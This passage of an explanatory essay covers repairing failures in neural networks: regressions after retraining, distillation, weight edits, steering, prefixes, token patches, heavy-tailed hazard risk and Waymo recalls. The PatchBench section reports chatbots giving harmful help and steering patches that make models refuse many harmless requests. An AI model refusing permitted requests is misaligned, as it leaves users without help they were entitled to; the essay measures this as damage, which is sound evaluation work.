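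*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in language tasks. Retraining BERT with a different random seed turned between 2.3 and 4.2 percent of its answers from right to wrong on four tasks, while its accuracy changed by less than one point. Switching to a larger BERT improved recognition of duplicate questions by 0.35 points, but 2.82 percent of the answers went from right to wrong. In tasks with more complex outputs, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that as many as three in ten of a new model's errors were on inputs the old one had handled correctly.

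Recent language models show negative flips too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models released between 2023 and 2025. They report negative flips as a share of the old model's right answers instead of all inputs, so the rate in the example above would be 40/900, or 4.4 percent. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by 3.1 points, but the new model got 2.6 percent of the old one's right answers wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but the new model got 365 of the old one's 1,245 right answers wrong, or 29 percent.

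Many of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The old model had answered fewer than half the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and the flips were concentrated among its low-confidence answers. A model that guessed at random among four options before and after an update would appear to lose three-quarters of its right answers by chance alone. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore adjusts for guessing, using the number of options and the overall accuracy. These updates also changed much more than the training data, so they show how common regressions are but not how many come from adding corner cases.

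Staying with the old version can also mean giving up correct answers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used language models to judge search results and found a regression rate of 6.7 percent when moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Moving back would have lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's correct judgments.

Even a low flip rate is a nuisance for an engineer with a growing list of repaired corner cases. Suppose she keeps 100 pictures related to earlier failures as permanent regression tests and leaves them out of training. If each has an independent 4 percent chance of flipping at the next update, the chance that all 100 still pass is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or less than 2 percent. The true risk may well be higher, since Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tend to occur on pictures that networks are relatively uncertain about. An update can also leave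 an answer correct but make it easier to attack, a loss that *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts separately.

### Keeping the old network's correct answers

Engineers can reduce negative flips by making the new network imitate the old one, a technique called distillation. Plain distillation also copies the old network's mistakes, so Yan and colleagues put more weight on the pictures that the old network had classified correctly:

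total loss = ordinary loss + Σ (α + β · c) · distance between the new and old outputs

Here c is 1 if the old network was right about a training picture and 0 if it was wrong. With α at 1 and β at 5, the new network's output on a picture the old one got right counts six times as much as on one it got wrong. For two networks of the same design and training data, this weighting reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 percent and increased the error rate by only 0.2 points. Plain distillation reduced the flip rate to 3.90 percent. Giving extra weight to the pictures the old network had classified correctly, without copying its outputs, reduced the flip rate only to 5.72 percent.

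Retraining breaks more when the new network has more to learn. The table shows the results for the update that doubled the training data. The share of fixed pictures is calculated from the other figures.

| Method | Error before | Error after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.6% | 23.7% | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| Weighted distillation | 28.5% | 24.8% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| Ensembles | 26.4% | 22.1% | 7.1% | 2.8% |

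Weighted distillation prevented about 1.1 points of new errors but gave up about 2.4 points of repairs. That would be a poor trade for a photo album, but an engineer might accept it if other software relied on the old answers, or if the prevented errors involved pedestrians and the lost repairs involved dog breeds. The flip rate counts all of these equally, but Xie and colleagues suggest that engineers can also measure it on a collection of critical cases.

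An ensemble runs several networks with different random starts and averages their outputs, which tends to cancel out the quirks of any one start. Yan and colleagues reduced the flip rate to 1.70 percent by using 16 networks for the old version and 16 for the new one, but every prediction took 16 times as much computation. In the language tasks, ensembles worked better than distillation when both versions used the same model, but distillation did better when the new model was larger.

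Other methods keep the old network in use. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites work by Schumann and colleagues on weight interpolation, which uses weights partway between the old and new ones. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. In one of their three examples, this recovered 29 percent of the lost answers and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, it brought no clear gain, because the old model also failed on some of the requests that the new one would have got right.

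### Forgetting and replay

The damage can be much greater if an engineer continues training on the new cases alone. Suppose a single unit decides whether a picture shows a vehicle. It adds 0.5 if there are wheels and 0.1 if there is a shadow on the road, and a positive total means "vehicle". A real car has both, so its total is 0.6. A billboard showing a car has wheels but no shadow, so its total is 0.5 and the unit wrongly classifies it as a vehicle.

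The engineer trains only on billboards until the weight for wheels falls to −0.2. The weight for shadows stays at 0.1, because the billboards have no shadows and training on them doesn't change it. The unit now gets billboards right, but the total for a real car is −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so it misses every car. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happened because the training data contained no cars, so missing them did not increase the loss.

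The standard remedy is replay, mixing old examples with the new ones. With both cars and billboards in the data, training can lower the weight for wheels to −0.2 and raise the weight for shadows to 0.5. The billboard's total is then −0.2 and the car's is 0.3, so both answers are right. Most of the experiments above used some form of replay. Tian and colleagues retrained on the original data as well as the rain and fog images, and Theocharous and colleagues mixed 3,789 generated frames with 4,031 real samples. Neither DeepTest nor *A-Eye* included a comparison run without the old data, so they don't show how much forgetting replay prevented.

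Replaying old examples during retraining does not guarantee that a network will keep all its correct answers. When Yan and colleagues doubled the training data, the new network trained on all the pictures the old one had used, yet 4 percent of the test pictures still went from right to wrong. They found these negative flips among the training pictures too. Including old examples keeps the average loss on familiar inputs low, but training can still correct one familiar picture at the expense of another.

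Engineers who retrain large language models also have to know which abilities to check. *CapTrack* (2026) measured what models lost when developers trained them further on legal or medical material. The losses extended well beyond factual knowledge and were worst in robustness and default behaviours, meaning what a model does without specific instructions. A developer who retrains a chatbot on difficult legal questions and then tests only its general knowledge could easily miss these losses.

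## Whether a trained network can be patched without retraining

Engineers can patch at least some failures in a trained network without retraining it, so Ouyang and colleagues' advice to retrain rather than patch is only partly right. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, and most of the patches still needed some data, though often very little.

An engineer can patch a network by changing its weights or its activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. The engineer can also alter the input itself, or write ordinary code that runs beside the network and takes over in certain cases. A good patch corrects the failure and others like it without changing correct answers, which ordinary retraining often fails to do.

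### Solving for new weights

The single unit that mistook a billboard for a vehicle shows how an engineer can calculate a patch. The unit adds 0.5 for wheels and 0.1 for a shadow on the road, and a positive total means "vehicle". Suppose the engineer wants the billboard, which has only wheels, to total at most −0.1, and a real car, which has both, to total at least 0.1. If a is the change to the weight for wheels and b is the change to the weight for shadows, the conditions are

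0.5 + a ≤ −0.1

0.6 + a + b ≥ 0.1

The smallest change, measured by |a| + |b|, is a = −0.6 and b = 0.1. Finding it is a linear program, which a solver can work out exactly with no training steps. Without the second condition, the solver would have changed only the weight for wheels. The car's total would then have fallen to zero, and the unit would have failed to detect the car.

The conditions protect only the inputs that the engineer lists. A real car has no shadow on an overcast day, so its total is now −0.1, and the unit misses a car that it recognised before the patch.

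In a deep network, the calculation is harder because each unit passes on its total only if that total is positive. Changing an early weight can switch later units on or off, so the output no longer depends on the weights in a simple way. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Sotoudeh and Thakur use two copies of the network. One determines which units are on, the other calculates the values, and the repair changes only the second. For any given input, the output is then a linear function of the weights in a single layer, so an ordinary solver can find the smallest change that produces the required outputs. In their small worked example, the solver changed two of the four numbers it could adjust, by 0.6 and about 1.13.

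Fu and Li point out in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) that retraining offers no such guarantee. They also warn that changing even one weight can affect a network's output on every input. The smallest change to the weights may therefore not produce the smallest change in behaviour.

### Editing what a language model writes

Researchers began editing weights on a larger scale with language models, because the facts these models store go out of date. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) traces this work to Meng and colleagues, who edited single facts in a GPT model with ROME in 2022 and extended the method to large numbers of facts with MEMIT in 2023. Both methods find the layers that store a fact and calculate new weights for them directly.

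Later tests showed that edits can have side effects. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, cite studies in which many edits, made together or one after another, degraded a model's general abilities. They also tested AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT that tries to protect existing knowledge. After AlphaEdit repaired a single programming problem, they scored how closely each model's text matched reference solutions to 32 other problems. The score fell by 10.8 percent in a small model and by 1.4 and 4.8 percent in two larger ones.

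Gu and colleagues wanted to repair models that write code for outdated versions of software libraries. For example, a library may remove a setting called "loop" from one of its functions, but a model trained on older code keeps including it. Given a description of the new function and one correct solution, their method runs the model over the solution and checks every token (a word or piece of a word). A token fails unless its score is at least 5 higher than that of the strongest alternative. The method then selects a few neurons (units in the network) and calculates what each should add to the model's internal state so that all the failing tokens reach this margin together.

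Correcting the tokens one at a time works badly because they share neurons. Suppose two tokens each need 6 more points, and every point given to one takes half a point from the other. Giving the first token 6 leaves the second needing 9, and adding those 9 takes 4.5 from the first. Solving for both at once gives each token a correction of 12, which leaves a gain of 6 after the other token's correction takes 6 away. In the experiments, the share of tasks solved was 34.2 percentage points lower with a token-by-token version than with the joint one.

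The joint method raised the share of tasks solved from 20.1 to 66.7 percent, averaged over three models and two programming languages. The best of the three alternatives reached 48.4 percent. A repair took 2.7 seconds and changed less than one percent of the neurons of the relevant kind. On the 32 other problems, the text-matching score fell by 4.1 percent in the small model and by 0.1 and 2.0 percent in the two larger ones.

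Gu and colleagues also tested an assumption from ordinary debugging, that the part that causes an error is the part to patch. They ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the choice between the right token and the wrong one. They then calculated a patch that could change any neuron in the selected layers and listed the neurons it changed most. The overlap between the lists was only 0.15 to 0.20. Two lists of 100 neurons that share 30, for example, have an overlap of 30/170, or about 0.18. Lists drawn at random would have had an overlap of about 0.02, so the ranking gives some indication of which neurons a patch will change, but not a reliable one.

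Patching the blamed neurons can still work. The joint method itself chooses neurons by blame, and it works because changing any of many different sets of neurons can repair the network. For faulty training programs, Kim and colleagues likewise found dozens of repairs that did as well as the accepted one.

It is less certain how far the repairs generalise. The test used the same programming task as the repair, reworded and without the description of the new function. It shows that a model can produce the correct solution when the request is worded differently, but not that the model will use the new function in another program. Gu and colleagues also started every repair from the original weights, so the results do not show what happens to a model after a hundred such patches.

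### A weight edit, step by step

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had one language model repair another. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeats the same few lines until it reaches its length limit, and asked it to make the model better at mathematics without training. GPT-6 Astra could run the small model up to 50 times, each time on a batch of practice problems or other texts. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from the published logs.

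GPT-6 Astra first wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a passage of productive reasoning and a version that repeated itself without making progress. It ran these through Qwen and averaged the model's internal state over each kind of text. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction u in which the state moves when the model is looping.

It then looked for weights that push the state in that direction. Part of each layer adds up a fixed set of vectors, w₁, w₂ and so on, in amounts that depend on the text. The product u·wⱼ measures how far vector j points towards looping. The edit was

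new wⱼ = wⱼ − α · (u·wⱼ) · u

If a vector has a looping component of 0.2, an α of 1 reduces that component to zero. An α of 6 changes it to 0.2 − (6 × 0.2) = −1.0, so the vector pushes the model away from looping.

The vectors and α were chosen by trial and error on practice problems, of which the unedited model solved about 9 percent. Applying an α of 1 to every vector in two layers raised this to 33 percent, and an α of 3 raised it to 48 percent. Using a random direction instead of u gave only 12.5 percent, so the direction mattered. The final edit applied an α of 6 to the 64 vectors in each layer that contributed most to looping. It changed 0.016 percent of the model's weights, and the edited model solved 55 percent of the problems.

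On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, and the share of answers that ran out of space fell from 93 to 33 percent. The edit also raised the score on a standard instruction-following test from 21.0 to 62.3 percent, although that was not its aim. It repaired a behaviour rather than particular inputs, since the loops had the same internal cause whatever the subject. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*, re-ran MATH-500 and got 51.5 percent with the edit and 7.7 percent without it. The paper also shows that a better benchmark score does not capture all of an edit's effects.

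The edit reduced looping but taught the model no mathematics. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points to a control experiment with Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, in which GPT-6 Astra raised accuracy only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent. He also notes that the researchers ran each version of the experiment only once. With 25 runs of the model instead of 50, the edit raised MATH-500 accuracy only to 14.1 percent, so another attempt with 50 might have produced a quite different result. The researchers also did not compare the edit with easier ways to stop loops, such as changing how the program picks each word.

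Most of this could be done without a language model. Barry chose the weights with a linear program, using constraints like those for the billboard and the car. The edit had to push the state away from u by at least a set amount on looping text, and hardly at all on productive text. With the same direction u, his solver changed 16,291 weights instead of 130,188 and did about as well. In his tests, its edit scored 51.7 percent on MATH-500, compared with 50.9 percent for the original. When a simple repetition detector supplied the direction instead, the score was 47.8 percent. The solver needed examples of both kinds of text, which came from the model's own output.

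Other repairs of this sort are promising but small. Maier describes a network that had to back a toy car up before jumping a ramp and failed in all 256 attempts. After GPT-6 Astra edited 3.5 percent of its weights, it succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Claude Opus 5.5 repaired clinical decision networks of 433 weights by changing a median of three. It also cites evidence that GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457, which are still far smaller than most networks in use. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the editing model received sixteen worked examples of the task, so this approach still needed a little data.

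### Steering the activations

An engineer can also leave the weights alone and add a vector to the activations each time the model runs. Barry reports that such a steering vector has the same effect as the weight edit on Qwen's loops. The vector is easy to switch off, but whoever runs the model needs access to its internals to apply it.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured the damage such methods do. For each of eight chatbot models, they collected 50 cases in which the model had given harmful help that it should have refused. They tested four steering methods on four of the models. For each case they generated 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, which the patched model should refuse, and ten harmless requests, which it should answer. Five of the harmless requests had the same form as the original request, and five reused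 its alarming words in an innocent context.

The table gives some of the results in percent, with the change on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in percentage points.

| Model and method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 40.1 → 92.5 | 98.6 → 94.2 | −4.9 |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 31.2 → 81.5 | 97.1 → 70.8 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4B, AdaSteer | 18.2 → 87.6 | 98.8 → 86.7 | −4.0 |
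| Gemma 4B, AST | 18.2 → 87.1 | 98.8 → 28.4 | −17.2 |

The two Gemma patches would look equally good to an engineer who checked only the harmful requests, but one also made the model refuse most of the harmless requests. The Llama patch is more worrying because a general test shows almost no damage, yet the model refuses more than a quarter of the harmless requests similar to the repaired failure. Engineers therefore need both a broad test of ability and regression tests that resemble the failure.

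The damage also depends on the model. AlphaSteer did well on Qwen, but it made Llama refuse many harmless requests that resembled harmful ones only in form. All four methods strengthen a general tendency to refuse and were not designed to correct only one answer. That probably explains why they work on paraphrases but also make models refuse harmless requests.

### Changing what the network receives

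Vendors of language models would like to ship small fixes between major versions. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with a learned prefix, 50 vectors that a program places in front of every prompt. The vectors act like an instruction, but they need not correspond to any words. For Llama 2, the prefix takes up 4.7 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model.

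Making the prefix takes data and training, although its name suggests a software patch. Arif and colleagues first trained the 50 vectors to imitate the responses of a safer model, then trained them further on pairs of responses, one safe and one toxic. The model's weights stayed fixed. Training took 1.7 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for a common method that trains a small set of added weights. If no safer model exists, someone has to supply good responses another way.

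The prefix was tested on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, with 25 responses drawn for each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic response fell from 99.2 to 12.5 percent for Llama 2 and from 98.3 to 45.8 percent for Llama 3. A plain instruction to "Generate safe responses" reduced the share only to 83.1 percent for Llama 2 and 89.1 percent for Llama 3. The prefix also made the responses less fluent. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 8.7 to 10.9 for Llama 2 and from 8.0 to 14.4 for Llama 3.

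These prefixes did not combine well, whereas software patches usually do. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix against toxicity and another against gender bias. The toxicity prefix was weaker in this experiment and left 43 percent of prompts with a toxic response. Averaging the two prefixes raised that to 100 percent, the same as with no patch. Freezing the toxicity prefix and training a second one to follow it gave 83 percent. The best compromise, at 58 percent, was a single prefix trained on toxicity and then on bias, with some of the toxicity examples replayed. These results give little support to the paper's conclusion that simply joining prefixes can cover several risks.

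In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) change the input in a much more controlled way. A tokenizer splits text into tokens by merging short pieces into longer ones according to a list of rules. Some tokens are faulty, often because they were rare in training. A model that received "fortawesome" as one token described a game about building forts, but when it received "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons. An obvious repair is to delete the rule that creates the faulty token.

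Tang and colleagues tried to patch Qwen3.8-27B without retraining by deleting rules that produced faulty tokens. This repaired 40.7 percent of the faulty tokens but broke 6.5 percent of the normal ones, and the total number of faulty tokens went up. One deleted rule had produced the faulty token "rastructure", which was also a step in building the normal token "Infrastructure". The same problem occurs in software, where changing shared code for one purpose often breaks another.

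GlitchPatch leaves the rules alone. After the tokenizer has split the text, a small program looks up each token in a table and replaces the faulty ones with other tokens that spell the same thing. To choose a replacement, the researchers ran 12 test prompts and calculated

score = (failed tests now passed) / 12 − 2 · (passed tests now failed) / (tests passed before) − 0.02 · (tokens added) / 8

Suppose a model passes four of twelve tests with the original token. One replacement corrects seven of the eight failures but breaks one of the four passes and adds two tokens, so it scores 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.005, or about 0.08. Another corrects only four failures but breaks no passes and also adds two tokens. It scores 0.333 − 0.005, or about 0.33, so it ranks higher. A replacement must also pass seven separate tests before it enters the table.

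Across ten models, this repaired an average of 85.1 percent of the faulty tokens, compared with 70.7 percent for the best method that works inside the model. No normal token became faulty, because text without a listed token reaches the model unchanged. In text that does contain a listed token, a replacement could still make a correct answer wrong.

A token counted as repaired if the model could repeat it, spell it and count its characters. On more practical tasks, such as answering questions about a name or completing code, accuracy rose from 45.2 to 67.8 percent, but many errors remained. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5 percent of the faulty tokens had no alternative spelling, so this method could not repair them. Engineers also have to rebuild the table whenever the model changes, which took 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight processors.

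### Code beside the network

A programmer can write code that bypasses the network for certain inputs, much as vehicle operators use rules and operating limits. This code is as predictable as any other program, provided it detects the right inputs. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Youngseong Kim adds new facts to a language model through an editing layer outside the network. After 10,000 sequential additions, each taking 12 milliseconds, the system correctly answered 99.9 percent of the edited questions and 97.4 percent of paraphrases. When the facts were instead trained into the weights, the model recalled at most 36.3 percent of them, and its perplexity rose above 1,000, meaning it could barely handle ordinary text.

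After 10,000 edits, the layer left 98.2 percent of unrelated answers unchanged. That is very good but weaker than GlitchPatch's guarantee, probably because recognizing a paraphrase is less clear-cut than matching a token, which only requires comparing two numbers.

### Which corner cases suit a patch

The methods differ most in how widely a correction applies and in what engineers need to calculate it.

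| Patch | What it corrects | What it needs | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* | Listed inputs | Those inputs and their correct outputs | No guarantee for unlisted inputs |
| Gu and colleagues | One programming task, however worded | A description and one solution | Small, larger in a small model |
| Takehi and colleagues | A behaviour | Eight short texts and practice problems | None on the reported tests |
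| Steering methods in *PatchBench* | A behaviour | A direction inside the model | 3 to 70 points fewer harmless requests answered |
| Arif and colleagues | A behaviour | Many responses from a safer model | Less fluent text |
| Tang and colleagues | Listed tokens in any text | Test prompts | None where no listed token occurs |
| Kim | Listed facts and most paraphrases | The facts | 1.8 percent of unrelated answers changed |

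Patching works best when a program can recognise the failing input exactly. A faulty token is always the same number, so one rule covers every text in which it appears. Patching also works when the network already has the ability it needs but a single internal cause stops it from using that ability, as with Qwen's loops. For the same reason, patching might work for the rare facts that Ye and colleagues found stored but not expressed in a language model, although any fact the model never learned would have to be supplied.

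Patching is harder for the corner cases that matter most for driving. An engineer could use a linear program to guarantee that a camera network recognises one side-view photograph of a trailer, but the guarantee would not cover the next trailer, because its pixels would be different. Nobody can write a rule that picks out every side view of a trailer, because such a rule would itself be the missing detector. The engineer could instead list many photographs of trailers, along with many ordinary scenes that the patch must leave alone. The patch would then need much the same data as retraining, though the engineer could still choose it for its guarantee on the listed pictures.

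Changing the weights cannot help with the blurred shape at dusk, because the camera did not record enough detail. It also cannot help with the person on a poster until somebody decides what the correct output is.

None of these experiments patched a camera network for a rare kind of road scene and compared the result with retraining. A fair comparison would give both methods the same hundred pictures of trailers, test the resulting networks on trailers from other roads, and count the ordinary scenes that the original network handled correctly but each new one gets wrong.

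## Whether rare cases run out, and how operators fix real failures

Even if every repair worked and broke nothing else, a company that fixes failures one at a time would finish only if new kinds of failure began to run out. Whether they do depends on how many kinds of hazard make up the remaining risk.

### Two tails with the same total

Suppose a robotaxi service faces 100 hazards, each of which turns up on one trip in 1,000. A second service faces 100,000 hazards, each of which turns up on one trip in 1,000,000. Both services meet a hazard about once every ten trips:

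100 × 1/1,000 = 100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 per trip

Engineers at each service then fix 50 hazards. The rate falls by half at the first service, to 0.05, but by only 0.05 percent at the second, to 0.09995, a change nobody would notice.

Koopman (2018) made this argument in slides for a NASA workshop, using test miles instead of trips. In his example, cars meet an unsafe surprise every million miles on average, and their developer tests them for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs about ten times during testing, and with luck the developer fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs about once in 100 billion miles, so testing uncovers only about 1 percent of them. Fixing those roughly 1,000 faults would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

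Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post on the same argument, warns that such a tail could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. The claim that real roads follow this pattern is a conjecture, not a measurement, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide that describes the real world this way.

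Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, a message to a system safety mailing list, passed on Koopman's point that very rare events become visible once a company puts many more cars on the road. A test fleet that drives a million miles a year would take about a century to encounter a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles. A fleet that drives a billion miles a year would encounter it ten times a year. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions reports that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover Koopman's billion miles every year. With the heavier of his two tails, they would also encounter 1,000 surprises a year, nearly all of them new at first.

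### Estimating what nobody has seen

An operator can estimate how much of the tail is still unseen from the failures it already has on file. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all cases seen)

The estimate works because a case removed at random from the file can stand in for the next one to arrive. The removed case is new to the rest of the file only if it was the sole example of its kind. If an operator has 200 failures on file and 60 of them are the sole examples of their kind, the next failure has about a 30 percent chance of being of a new kind.

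Koopman's two developers would each have recorded about 1,000 surprises after a billion miles. The one with 100 kinds of surprise would have almost no singletons, so the estimate would be close to zero. The other would have about 990 singletons, so the estimate would be 99 percent. The difference would already be clear after 100 million miles and about 100 surprises, when the estimates would be roughly 37 percent and nearly 100 percent. The same reasoning applies to training data. In Feldman's example, where singletons made up about 17 percent of the dataset, roughly one new picture in six would come from a subpopulation that the dataset lacked.

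The estimate depends heavily on how engineers sort the cases. If they group together every case of a car wrongly entering a construction zone, there are few singletons, but if they separate the cases by road layout, lighting and type of barrier, nearly every case is a singleton. The method also assumes that cases are independent and that conditions stay the same, whereas a robotaxi company keeps changing its software and moving into new cities. The estimate gives the chance of a new kind of case but not its severity, which could range from a blocked driveway to a fatal crash.

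### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, asked in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to go to demonstrate that they are safe. If the true rate of deaths is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below r, a developer needs that chance to be 5 percent or less:

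n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are about as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are somewhat safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

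A large fleet can now drive that distance. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts Waymo's fleet at 4,488 cars, which would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months if each car drove 50,000 miles a year. But the cars would not run the same software for 15 months. A good record under one version is only indirect evidence about the next, and one of Waymo's 2025 updates caused a failure that earlier versions had not shown.

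Rarity makes training harder as well as testing, a problem Liu and Feng (2024) call the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles*. When dangerous events are a tiny part of the data, most examples carry no information about them, and what a network learns from the few that do can vary greatly between samples. Even the simplest task, estimating how often an event occurs, can require a lot of data. With n examples and a true frequency of p, the typical relative error is about 1/√(np), so for an event that occurs once in a million examples, an error of 10 percent requires 100 million examples. Liu and Feng suggest training mainly on the informative examples, improving how well networks generalise from limited data, and making dangerous situations less common.

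People who test self-driving systems also want more rare cases. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and identified seven demands in their answers. The first was for more diverse corner cases. The respondents were not a random sample. Most came from research institutes, and 5,200 emails produced only 206 replies, many of them incomplete. The survey can't show how many kinds of case remain, but testers would probably not ask for more variety if they had nearly exhausted it.

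### Reasons for optimism

The tail arithmetic assumes that each fix removes one hazard, but a fix could remove many related hazards if the network generalises well. If each of the 50 fixes at the second robotaxi service removed 100 hazards, the rate would fall by 5 percent instead of 0.05 percent. If each removed 1,000, the rate would fall by half, as it did at the first service. The experiments in which networks added up unseen combinations of digits suggest that this can happen with a suitable architecture, but those in which networks resisted one kind of altered picture and failed on another suggest that engineers shouldn't count on it.

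In simulation, a developer can show a network as many examples as it needs of a situation that occurs once in a million trips. Training on generated near-collisions cut one planner's collision rate almost in half. World models, networks that generate how a scene would look and unfold, make such scenes easier to vary because nobody has to build each one by hand. They are most useful for hazards that somebody has already thought of. World models are themselves trained on recordings, so they may depict a kind of event badly, or never produce it, if the recordings contain hardly any examples.

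An operator may not need to eliminate every corner case. People meet unfamiliar situations too, and a car can be safer than a human driver on average even if its corner cases never run out. Rivers reports Waymo's statement that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. An earlier study, published in 2024 by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. It found nine claims for property damage, where about 78 were expected, and two for injuries, where about 26 were expected. With so few injury claims, the true average could well be 6, but chance is a very poor explanation for the gap between 2 and 26. The study is not independent evidence because Waymo took part in it, although insurance claims are harder for a company to define in its own favour than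 many other measures.

These are good results, but they don't measure how well the cars handle rare cases. The crash figures don't count a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### Hazards with nothing broken

Carmakers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a bug in the braking code. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because the system as designed cannot handle a situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. The 2016 Tesla crash fits the second category well.

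ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers redesign the system to reduce the known hazardous situations, and they search for unknown ones so they can address those too. The standard calls for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is more realistic than requiring developers to find every hazardous situation. That evidence is still hard to get when the distribution of situations has a heavy tail.

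NHTSA (2026) is investigating a crash that shows how hard it can be to tell a fault from a limitation. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. It was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Even if the sensors and code all worked as intended, it would still be unclear how fast the car should have been driving there.

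Besides improving a system, developers can narrow its operational design domain, which may specify cities, types of road, speeds, hours and weather. Waymo's cars operate at Level 4. According to a footnote in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Level 4 car does all the driving within specific areas or conditions, and should come to a safe stop without human help if something fails.

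Narrowing the domain is often the quickest fix because it needs no new training data, but the operator gives up the trips on which the hazard occurs. It also works only if a program can tell when the car is about to leave the domain. That is easy when the domain excludes freeways, which are on the map, and much harder when it excludes a situation such as a police officer who has just stepped into the road.

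### A pole, gates and chains

Recall filings give the most detailed public record of how a robotaxi company repairs failures. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo recalled 672 cars the next month. Its recall report said the software had given the pole a low damage score, which rates how much harm a collision with an object would do. The map also showed no hard edge between the pole and the part of the alley where cars could drive. Waymo corrected the scoring and changed the maps.

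Poles are among the most common objects beside a road, so a simple shortage of pole pictures seems an unlikely cause. The failure required a pole inside the roadway, a path that led past it and a missing edge on the map, which makes it a corner case in the old engineering sense. The map change resembles an ordinary software patch. The scoring correction could have been a patch or retraining, and Waymo did not specify which. None of its later recalls described here involves a pole.

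The next year's recall was for software that could let cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars with software older than the November 7, 2024 release. Waymo filed it on May 12, 2025, six months after that release. Such a recall puts a software update on the public record without requiring any car to visit a garage. Because a chain across a driveway is thin and hangs in mid-air, the sensors might miss it, a network might fail to detect it in the sensor data, or a planner might treat it as passable. Each fault would need a different repair, and a version number doesn't identify which one was fixed.

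### School buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause unusually clearly in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars.

The cars had features meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features hadn't caused this problem until a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and moved it on to make room. This is a regression, and regression tests with stopped school buses might have caught it.

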